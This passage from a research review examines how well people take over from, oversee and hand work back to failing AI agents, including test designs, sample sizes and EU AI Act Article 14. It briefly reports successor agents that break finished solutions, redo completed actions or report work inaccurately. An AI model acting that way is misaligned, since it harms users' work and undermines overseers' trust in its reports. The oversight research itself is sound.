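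Some students could still see the game during a short warning before each interruption, while others saw a blank screen. With an 8-second warning, those who could see the game resumed faster, which suggests that people use their last look at a task to prepare to return to it. Seeing the game made no difference with warnings of 2 or 4 seconds. Someone who gave a task to an agent an hour ago has had no such look, because the work has changed since she last saw it.

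The students' total scores varied too much to show any effect. Altmann and Trafton point out that people can also make up for an interruption by working more efficiently afterwards, which hides its effect on any overall total. This is a reason to time the stages of a recovery as well as the whole.

Errors can rise even when people restart almost as fast as usual. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions in a fixed order, with nothing on the screen to show which came next. Occasionally they had to stop and type a few characters. After interruptions of about 4.4 seconds, they did the wrong step next 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% normally, but took only 0.3 seconds longer. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds raised the error rate from 2.0% to 4.3% and had no detectable effect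 on speed.

The error rate was back to normal by the second step. When students chose the right step, they performed it as accurately as usual, so they had lost only their place in the sequence. After the longer interruptions, their most common mistake was repeating the step they had just done. For the clerk, that would mean entering an invoice twice and perhaps paying a supplier twice.

Most earlier experiments had found the opposite, that people restarted more slowly but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the screens in those experiments showed enough information for people to work out where they had been if they took the time. Losing their place may therefore slow people down in one program and cause errors in another, so a test that records only speed or only errors could miss the problem.

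A slow restart can also be a good sign. In two data entry experiments, *Recovering from an interruption* (2013) found that people resumed more slowly and made fewer errors when an error delayed them longer. They also made fewer errors when the software locked them out for 10 seconds after an interruption, because they couldn't rush back in. In *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, Altmann and Trafton (2015) added one-second pauses at random to the seven-decision task and found that people kept their place better. However, Gould, Cox and colleagues found in *Now Check Your Input* that while short lockouts encouraged people to check what they had typed, longer ones encouraged them to switch to another task.

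These tasks are much smaller than most agent work. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that longer and more demanding interruptions made people slower to resume a task. The interruptions lasted up to about a minute.

Programming tasks are closer in scale to agents' tasks. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber argue that a resumption lag of a few seconds is not very informative about programmers, so they measured "edit lag", the time from returning to the code to making the first change. They used recordings of almost 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. Among sessions that included an edit, programmers made the first one within a minute in only 10%, and after more than 30 minutes in about 30%. In the recordings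 that tracked where programmers looked, they made the first change without visiting another part of the code in 7.5% of sessions. When they looked around first, they visited seven places on average.

Edit lag would suit takeovers from coding agents better than the time to the first click, but it is hard to interpret. A programmer who makes no change for half an hour may be trying to remember what she was doing, or she may remember and be looking for a bug. Parnin and Rugaber suspect that debugging explains many of the longest lags. Their recordings also cover only the programming software and don't show what people read elsewhere.

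All of these people were returning to work they had been doing themselves. Someone who takes over from an agent has to learn what it did as well as recall what they wanted, so their delays will probably be longer. If programmers often need half an hour to start editing code they know, taking that long to start editing an agent's code is not evidence of a poor takeover.

### Measuring rediscovery cost

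In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media to prepare for interruptions. An agent's log and any notes it leaves could similarly help the person who takes over by reducing how much they have to rediscover.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this cost for AI agents that take over from other agents. They started a coding agent on each of 75 software problems and stopped it at set points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave them 181 handover points. A second agent then continued from exactly the same files, with one of four amounts of information about what had happened:

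- the files alone
- the files and the first agent's full log
- the files and a free-form summary
- the files and notes under fixed headings, such as which files changed, what the tests showed and what remained uncertain

They counted the events in the second agent's run, where an event is an action by the agent or a response from a tool. The table gives the median number of events, with the share of problems solved in brackets, for second agents built on each of three AI models.

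| Successor | Files alone | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46.4%) | 41 (52.5%) | 53 (51.4%) | 55 (50.8%) |
| Gemma | 49 (42.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 33 (44.2%) | 39 (43.6%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34.3%) | 73 (49.2%) | 123 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

A Qwen successor needed 58 fewer events with the full log than with the files alone, so rediscovering what the log contained took roughly that many events. The effect on success was smaller. The full log reliably raised the solve rate for all three successors, but the two kinds of notes did so only for Devstral. A benchmark that counted only solved problems would have missed most of the benefit of good notes.

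The solve rates also combine two different tasks. At 61 of the 181 handover points, the first agent had already solved the problem, and its successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At another 110, the problem was still unsolved, and successors given only the files solved just 14% to 24% of these. The published rates imply that Devstral, given only the files, broke at least 14 of the 61 finished solutions. Scores for human takeovers should separate these cases too, since a person may also take over after the agent has solved the problem.

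This method needs several changes to work with people. It should measure the minutes people spend, including time reading the notes. An agent can start from the same files four times with no memory of earlier attempts, but a person would remember them, so each version of the handover needs different people, and enough of them to average out differences in skill.

The full log might also lose its advantage. With the log included, a successor's starting instructions had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes. At six characters a word, 87,000 characters is about 14,500 words, which would take a person about an hour to read. A clerk who wants to know where the misreading began would probably do better with a page of notes or a log she can search.

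The lack of a note about the new layout would mainly have lengthened the 12 minutes between the clerk pausing the agent and finding the cause. If clerks who received the note took 4 minutes over the same step, its absence added about 8 minutes.

### Handover notes that mislead

A false note can be worse than none. If the agent began misreading at invoice 81 but its notes put the start at 90, a clerk who believes them will save some time but leave invoices 81 to 89 unchecked. KC and Budathoki saw hints of this. Gemma successors with notes solved slightly fewer of the unfinished problems than those with only the files, and the researchers warn that successors can trust a predecessor's interpretation too much.

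*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) scores the value of handover notes separately from the harm their errors could do. Thirteen university students spent ten minutes playing a game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients in different rooms. The game stopped before anyone could finish, and each student had five minutes to write a report that would let someone else carry on.

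The researchers know where everything is in the game, so they can estimate how much searching each true statement would save a successor. A report that gives a patient's exact room gets full credit for that item. If it narrows five possible rooms to two, it gets 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Each false statement adds a penalty equal to the searching needed to find that kind of information from scratch. They keep the savings and penalties separate, because combining them requires deciding how much worse a false statement is than a missing one. Bishop and colleagues used a factor of three for a summary figure, but they chose the factor by hand and drew no conclusions from the figure.

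By this measure, the students' own reports saved a median of 159 units of searching and contained 136 units of misinformation. Software that wrote new reports after comparing the students' reports with the game's automatic record of events saved 549 units, with 46 of misinformation. Reports from the automatic record alone contained almost no false statements but saved less, because the record left out what the patients had said. Asking the same AI model to write a report directly from both sources saved about as much as the comparison software but produced 180 units of misinformation. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did well on both measures without the extra software, which may already weaken the case for that design.

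The savings are estimates, because no second player used the reports. A real successor might ignore a true statement, recognize a false one, or find a patient's room by accident on the way to another. To test the measure, researchers would need to give the reports to new players and check whether those with higher-scoring reports finish sooner and make fewer wrong trips.

The score also doesn't count advice. About 35% of the clauses in the students' reports passed on lessons from experience, such as dealing with one patient at a time. In office work, this may be the most useful part of a note. A clerk who learns that one supplier always bills in euros can check the rest of its invoices quickly, even though the advice doesn't describe any particular entry. Using the method on an open-ended task would also mean working out how much searching each fact would take, which is much easier in a game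 with a fixed map.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

For the invoices, finding the cause and completing the repair are timed separately, and experiments on AI agents suggest that success at finding the cause may be a poor predictor of success at the repair. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which agents had made a mistake while using desktop software. They had six agents resume their own failed runs, starting between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. The researchers recorded whether an agent recognised a problem, how much of the task it completed, and whether it completed the whole task in at least one of three attempts.

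Five steps after the mistake, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a problem in 44.0% of runs, the highest rate of any agent at any point, but completed none of the tasks. GPT 5.5 recognised a problem in 26.7% of runs from the same point and completed 24.3% of the tasks. Each agent was resuming its own failures, so Claude's may have been harder to repair. But recognition was also only weakly linked to success within agents. Averaged over the six, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of those in which it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but repaired only part of the damage or none of it.

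When GPT 5.5 started 25 steps after the mistake instead of 20, it recognised a problem more often (21.0% of runs, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had spread by then, and that the screenshot showing the original mistake was no longer among the 20 the agent could see. A person who takes over late may likewise see many signs of trouble but little evidence of how it began.

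These figures can't be used as estimates for people, who have other kinds of memory and usually know that something is wrong when they take over. It is still worth measuring separately whether people notice an error and whether they finish repairing it. The repair is easier to score because the researcher can inspect the files. An AI judge could look for signs of noticing in an agent's written record, but a person may notice an error and say nothing, and asking whether they have seen one reveals that there is one. A researcher could ask people to think aloud, or record when they first open the affected entry, though they may open it for some other reason.

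### Rating the repair

Checking the files shows whether the damage is gone, but two repairs with the same result can differ in ways that people care about. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* provides a rubric for judging repairs. The researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans for dealing with harm that an agent had caused, then grouped the participants' reasons into eight qualities, each scored from 1 to 5. The right-hand column applies these qualities to the invoices.

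| Quality | What the rater judges | For the clerk's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does the plan deal with all the harm? | She looks for every wrong entry, beyond the one in the alert |
| Focus | Does it stick to the core problem? | She doesn't reorganise the accounts along the way |
| Likelihood of success | Will it work as intended? | The amounts end up right |
| Speed | How quickly can someone carry out the whole plan? | She finishes before the payments go out |
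| Long-term resolution | Will it stop the problem from recurring? | She makes sure the agent can read the new layout |
| Side harms | Does it avoid creating new harm? | She leaves correct entries alone |
| Communication | Does it explain the problem and the solution well? | She tells her manager which payments were at risk |
| Autonomy | Does it respect people's choices and consult them? | She asks before holding back a supplier's payment |

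Another group of raters then applied the rubric to 1,130 pairs of plans and chose the better plan in each. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when this meant less thoroughness and long-term prevention. Their priorities also changed with the situation. For example, they gave more weight to good communication when the harm involved access to computer systems or mental health support.

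The raters often disagreed. For 130 pairs that two people rated independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two plans are equally popular, a kappa of 0.15 means that two raters choose the same one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers take the low agreement as a sign that there is no single right answer, but vague scales or hurried raters could also produce it. In either case, one rater's grade is weak evidence of how good a repair is.

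The raters also judged written plans for scenarios invented by an AI model, so the rubric needs adapting before anyone uses it on actual repairs. It should record whether the repair worked instead of rating its likelihood of success, and the time taken can replace the rating for speed. Raters remain useful for judging communication and autonomy, which logs don't measure directly. Averaging all eight ratings would let a polite explanation make up for wrong amounts. Another reason to check the result separately is that the raters preferred quick, narrow plans, so they would favour a clerk who fixed only the invoice in the alert.

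### When the person hands control back

A takeover often ends with a handback, which can mark the end of the recovery. Suppose the clerk has finished her repairs by 10:50, adds an instruction about the new currency column, and lets the agent enter the remaining invoices. The agent enters them correctly and she returns to her email. Here the handback marks a successful recovery, because the damage is gone and the agent can work normally.

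Now suppose that at 10:12 she still has no idea what went wrong. She types "please fix the currency errors", hands control back and returns to her email. If the recovery ends at the handback, it took her 6 minutes from the alert, compared with 44 for the careful version. The log doesn't show whether she gave up or made a good decision to delegate the repair. The agent might know which invoices it entered and be able to correct them faster than she could.

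An agent may not notice that the work handed back to it is still broken. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, no agent recognised an inherited problem in more than 44% of runs when nobody warned it. Handing back a finished repair is also risky, because the agent may undo it, much as Devstral spoiled solutions that were already complete. A note that says what the person changed and why would probably help in both cases, so a test could score the person's notes to the agent in the same way as the agent's notes to her.

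Keeping control can also mean different things, as with the handback rates of people who use browsing agents. The clerk may finish the last six invoices by hand because explaining the new layout to the agent would take longer, or she may do another hundred because she no longer trusts it.

A handback becomes informative when the researcher also records the state of the work at that moment, such as how many entries are still wrong and whether the clerk knows about them. Her reason for handing back helps too, and a one-line question would be enough to get it. Measurement should continue after the handback, because the agent can make new errors or the clerk may have to take over again. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues analysed, errors that became visible did so a median of 17 steps after the agent made them, and 60% of them only at the final step. A researcher who stopped watching ten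 steps after the handback would probably miss most of the errors made after it and record a relapse as a recovery.

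## How would a fair takeover test be run?

Scores for outcome and recovery are comparable only if people start from the same state of the same task. Experiments have not yet done this with people taking over from failing agents, but one benchmark does it with AI models.

### The closest existing model

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, introduce HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks in which one AI model continues another's unfinished work. They recorded what the first model did, cut the record at a fixed point and gave the same history to six successor models, so no successor could score higher by inheriting an easier job. In 300 tasks, the successor had to find the code relevant to a software fault. In the other 739, it continued work such as a customer's order and was scored against a list of 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria.

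Li, Maeda and colleagues dropped 391 of 1,130 candidate tasks of this second kind and kept only those that a successor could do with enough of the history but not without it. A test with people needs the same filter, because a task that anyone could finish without looking at the agent's work doesn't show how well people take over.

They also checked both what successors reported and what they did. In one task, the first model had already changed a customer's address and only had to file a final report. The notes recorded this, but a successor built on Qwen 3.5 Plus changed the address again and never filed the report. Across the six successors, structured notes raised the rate of correctly reporting finished work from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the rate of making the right number of address changes stayed at about 95%. People could also get better at describing a situation without acting any better,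 so a test should score their actions.

The successors in HSC-Bench continue unfinished work, much of it invented. A takeover test also has to cover finding and undoing an agent's mistakes, which HSC-Bench does not focus on.

### Freezing the handover points

The researcher first records every action an agent takes on a set of ordinary tasks. To recreate a moment from a run, software repeats the recorded actions in an isolated copy of the programs involved. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding tasks in *AgentBaton*, a study of when one AI model should pass work to another. Hu and colleagues, whose agents resumed their own failed runs, also turned off automatic updates and notifications and required each replay to reproduce the recorded state.

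The test should use errors the agent makes on its own, because people who spot a planted wrong click may still miss a plausible bad decision. Hu and colleagues traced 57.3% of the failures in their data to planning and perception, such as misreading a quantity and then using it in an order. They estimate that in two older datasets, one of them with deliberately planted errors, 71% to 84% of errors were slips in carrying out an action, such as an invalid click.

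The test should use the same runs for handovers at several distances from the mistake. Hu and colleagues had 602 handover points immediately after the mistake but only 231 at 25 steps after it, because many runs did not qualify for the later points. Comparing those two sets would mix the effect of a late takeover with differences between the runs.

All of their points come from failed runs. A takeover test also needs points where the agent is doing fine. Without them, the test couldn't measure how often people ruin runs that would have succeeded, and participants would soon learn that there is always an error to find.

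To sort the points, the researcher lets the agent continue from each one several times, but luck affects the results. If the agent has a 50% chance of success from every point, it will still fail five times out of five at about 3% of the points (1 in 32). Reusing those attempts as the baseline would make takeovers at these points look like rescues, so the scoring needs a fresh set of attempts.

### Four arms

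At each handover point, the test compares four arms, or groups that get different treatment.

| Arm | What happens | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent stops and asks the person to take over | It isolates diagnosis and repair, since the person knows she must act |
| Silent | The agent carries on without a signal while the person does another task, and she can step in at any time | It adds the work of noticing |
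| Agent alone | The agent carries on and nobody steps in | It is the no-takeover baseline |
| Whole task | A person does the task from the beginning without the agent | It shows whether inheriting the agent's work was better than never using it |

The silent arm is difficult to score because people choose when to step in. Suppose the handover point comes just before the agent starts misreading invoices. One clerk notices after 10 more invoices, another after 60, and a third never does. Comparing only the clerks who stepped in would leave out the worst failures of supervision. The researcher should therefore score everyone from the original handover point, including people who never acted. The researcher should also save the state of the work when each person steps in, to score their repairs separately.

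The whole-task arm matters because taking over unfinished work can be worse than starting from scratch. In experiments by Li, Jiang and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of a set of difficult coding tasks alone, but only 50.4% when it took over from a weaker model three-quarters of the way through that model's run. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well either way, but the takeover cost slightly more, at $5.74 per task compared with $5.32 alone. Similarly, a person who takes over could improve on the agent's result and still do worse than if they had done the whole task by hand.

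Every group should have the same deadline, and the whole-task group should start when the agent starts. Otherwise the test wouldn't count the time the agent used before the handover.

### Assigning and briefing people

In everyday use, people tend to take over runs that are already going badly, so the test has to assign participants to handover points at random. No participant should get the same task twice. One bookkeeper might get task A with a takeover request and task B with a silent failure, while the next gets the reverse pairing.

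Randomising at each tool call, as Sawarni and colleagues did, assumes that no run affects another. That is reasonable for software that starts afresh each time, but people remember previous runs. With people, randomising once per run and varying the order of the tasks is simpler.

Everyone who takes over should get the same kind of briefing, because the briefing alone can change the result. When GLM-5.3 took over early from the weaker model, it solved 51.3% of the tasks with the predecessor's history in its instructions and 62.8% with the history in a log file it could search. When the weaker model took over from GLM-5.3, it did better with the history in its instructions (61.1%) than with the log file (54.9%). If the request arm got a neat summary and the silent arm got a raw log, the test could not separate the effect of the request from that of the summary.

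The notes could be produced as in HSC-Bench, where a separate model wrote them without seeing the correct answers, and Li, Maeda and colleagues kept them the same length as the transcripts they were compared with. In a test with people, the notes should not reveal whether anything is wrong, and the time people spend reading them should count toward their takeover time. Notes for the silent arm have to follow the same rules whenever the person steps in.

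### What changes when the successors are people

People, unlike AI successors, get better at takeovers with practice, as drivers did after their first emergency. The researcher should therefore report each person's first takeover separately from later ones. A practice session on the software also helps, as long as it doesn't include a failure.

Participants will also expect errors. If half the handover points contain one, they will probably check much more carefully than someone whose agent fails once a month. But making failures rare yields less data from each participant. In a session of ten runs lasting ten minutes each, a person would meet five failures if half the runs fail, but only one if a tenth do. A reasonable compromise is to run the main test with frequent failures and a smaller group with rare ones, to estimate how much expecting errors helps.

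People also differ in skill, and bookkeepers vary in how well they know the software, the suppliers and accounting. AI models vary too. In HSC-Bench, the same notes helped at least one successor model on 536 of 739 continuation tasks but helped all six on only 48. A short test of each person's unaided work beforehand would let the researcher adjust for some of the differences between people.

### How many people?

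Suppose that 60% of runs end well in the silent arm, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% in the request arm. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each arm is:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 reflects the 80% chance of detection and the conventional 5% risk of a false positive. The sample size is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 150 runs per arm. With one run per person, the two arms need about 300 people. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 68%, would take about 560 runs per arm.

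Having each person do several runs reduces the number of people needed, but runs by the same person tend to have similar results, so the test needs more runs overall. Suppose the correlation between one person's runs is 0.2, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means identical results. If each person does six runs in one arm, the number of runs needed per arm grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, from 150 to 300. That takes 100 people in total.

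If each person instead does three runs in each arm, they act as their own comparison. The number of runs needed is then multiplied by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives 120 runs per arm, or 40 people. But this assumes that a takeover in one arm doesn't change how the person handles the next. Someone who has just received three requests might watch a silent agent more closely.

These figures cover only two arms. The agent-alone arm needs no participants, and the researcher can repeat it many times from each point. The whole-task arm needs participants and has the longest sessions.

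Adding more people to a test cannot make up for having too few tasks. The 2,250 points that Hu and colleagues collected come from 619 failed runs on 100 tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 2,250 independent points would. In part of HSC-Bench, Li, Maeda and colleagues accounted for this by treating all tasks from the same collection of code as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

Small tests are especially likely to miss damage to correct work. If people take over 30 times when the agent is working correctly and ruin nothing, the true disruption rate could still be about 10%.

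### One score or several?

Researchers disagree about whether to combine the measures into a single score. A single score helps a company choose between two agents, and it makes it harder for researchers to emphasise whichever measure is most flattering. But as with the composite driving scores, the result depends on the weights, and small changes to them can reverse it.

HSC-Bench shows how easily this happens. GPT-5.4 with structured notes met 92.8% of the criteria on average, but met every criterion in only 52.1% of tasks. When Kimi K2 had structured notes rather than a recent transcript, its average was 3.3 points lower, but it completed 67 more tasks perfectly. Li, Maeda and colleagues then added one criterion, about reporting an order's status. For five of the six successors, structured notes went from raising the share of perfect tasks to lowering it, although the reduction was statistically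 clear for only one of the five.

Reporting the measures side by side avoids the weights. The table gives invented averages for the 200 invoices.

| Arm | Wrong payments | Correct entries the person broke | Minutes from handover point to last repair | Minutes of the person's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 6 | 2 | 35 | 60 |
| Silent | 19 | 3 | 95 | 75 |
| Agent alone | 40 | – | – | 0 |
| Whole task | 4 | – | – | 200 |

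With a request, the clerk prevents 34 wrong payments in an hour. Doing the whole job by hand prevents 36 but takes over three times as long. Reporting time and payments separately lets a company decide whether two more correct payments are worth another 140 minutes, whereas a combined score would fix that tradeoff in advance.

The researcher can still guard against picking a flattering measure by naming one main outcome before collecting data. The best choice is probably the change in success rate compared with the agent alone, adjusted for how often the agent fails in real use. The adjustment can be large. At the rescue and disruption rates from the earlier example (a half and a fifth), taking over every run would raise the success rate by 15 points in a test where the agent alone would fail half the runs, but lower it by 13 points in an office where it would fail only a tenth.

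### How people could game the measures

Each measure has an easy way to score well without taking over well.

| Measure | Easy way to score well | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Pause the agent at the first sign of anything | Needless interruptions at healthy points |
| Noticing errors | Report an error every time | False reports at healthy points |
| Damage to correct work | Change nothing | Wrong entries that remain at the deadline |
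| Time to repair | Hand the task back at once | The state of the work at handback and afterwards |
| Effort | Stop early | The outcome |
| Outcome | Redo the whole task by hand | Effort, compared with the whole-task arm |

The last one is the hardest to deal with. A good bookkeeper could delete the agent's work, enter all 200 invoices herself and get a perfect result without finding out what went wrong. If most participants did this, the request arm would measure much the same thing as the whole-task arm, only with a later start. But restarting can also be good judgement, as the results for Kimi K3 suggest, so the test shouldn't forbid it. It is better to record who restarts and to include some tasks where restarting cannot work, such as one in which the agent has already posted 50 letters.

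The people running the test can game it too. A company selling an oversight tool could make takeovers look more helpful than they are by choosing takeover points where its agent is about to fail badly, or by giving the agent-alone arm too few steps to finish. Drawing the points at random under a published rule and giving every arm the same deadline would make this harder.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

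The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act apply to AI agents only if the agents count as high-risk systems, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes. An agent that screens job applicants probably would, while one that enters invoices probably would not.

The article says that people must be able to oversee such systems "effectively" while the systems are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

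- understand the system's limits and monitor it
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The list contains no time limit, success rate or other measure of how well a person intervenes. The clerk who left 39 wrong payments had the powers described in its last two items. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this duty doesn't cover how their interventions turn out.

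"Effectively" could mean more than this. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, but that thresholds are hard to set because there is "no ground truth" for what is safe enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this definition, taking over from a failing system is one form of effective oversight, and the agent-alone arm would provide the comparison needed. They also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

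Proposed compliance checks can be less demanding. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. A system could pass it even if its operators usually made things worse when they took over. A takeover test would fit naturally into another check, on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

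Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission's page shows no changes to the wording of Article 14.

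A measure of how well people intervene could come from two other sources. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. There is also a draft European standard on human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Germany's standards body, lists the draft as open for comment until 7 October 2026.
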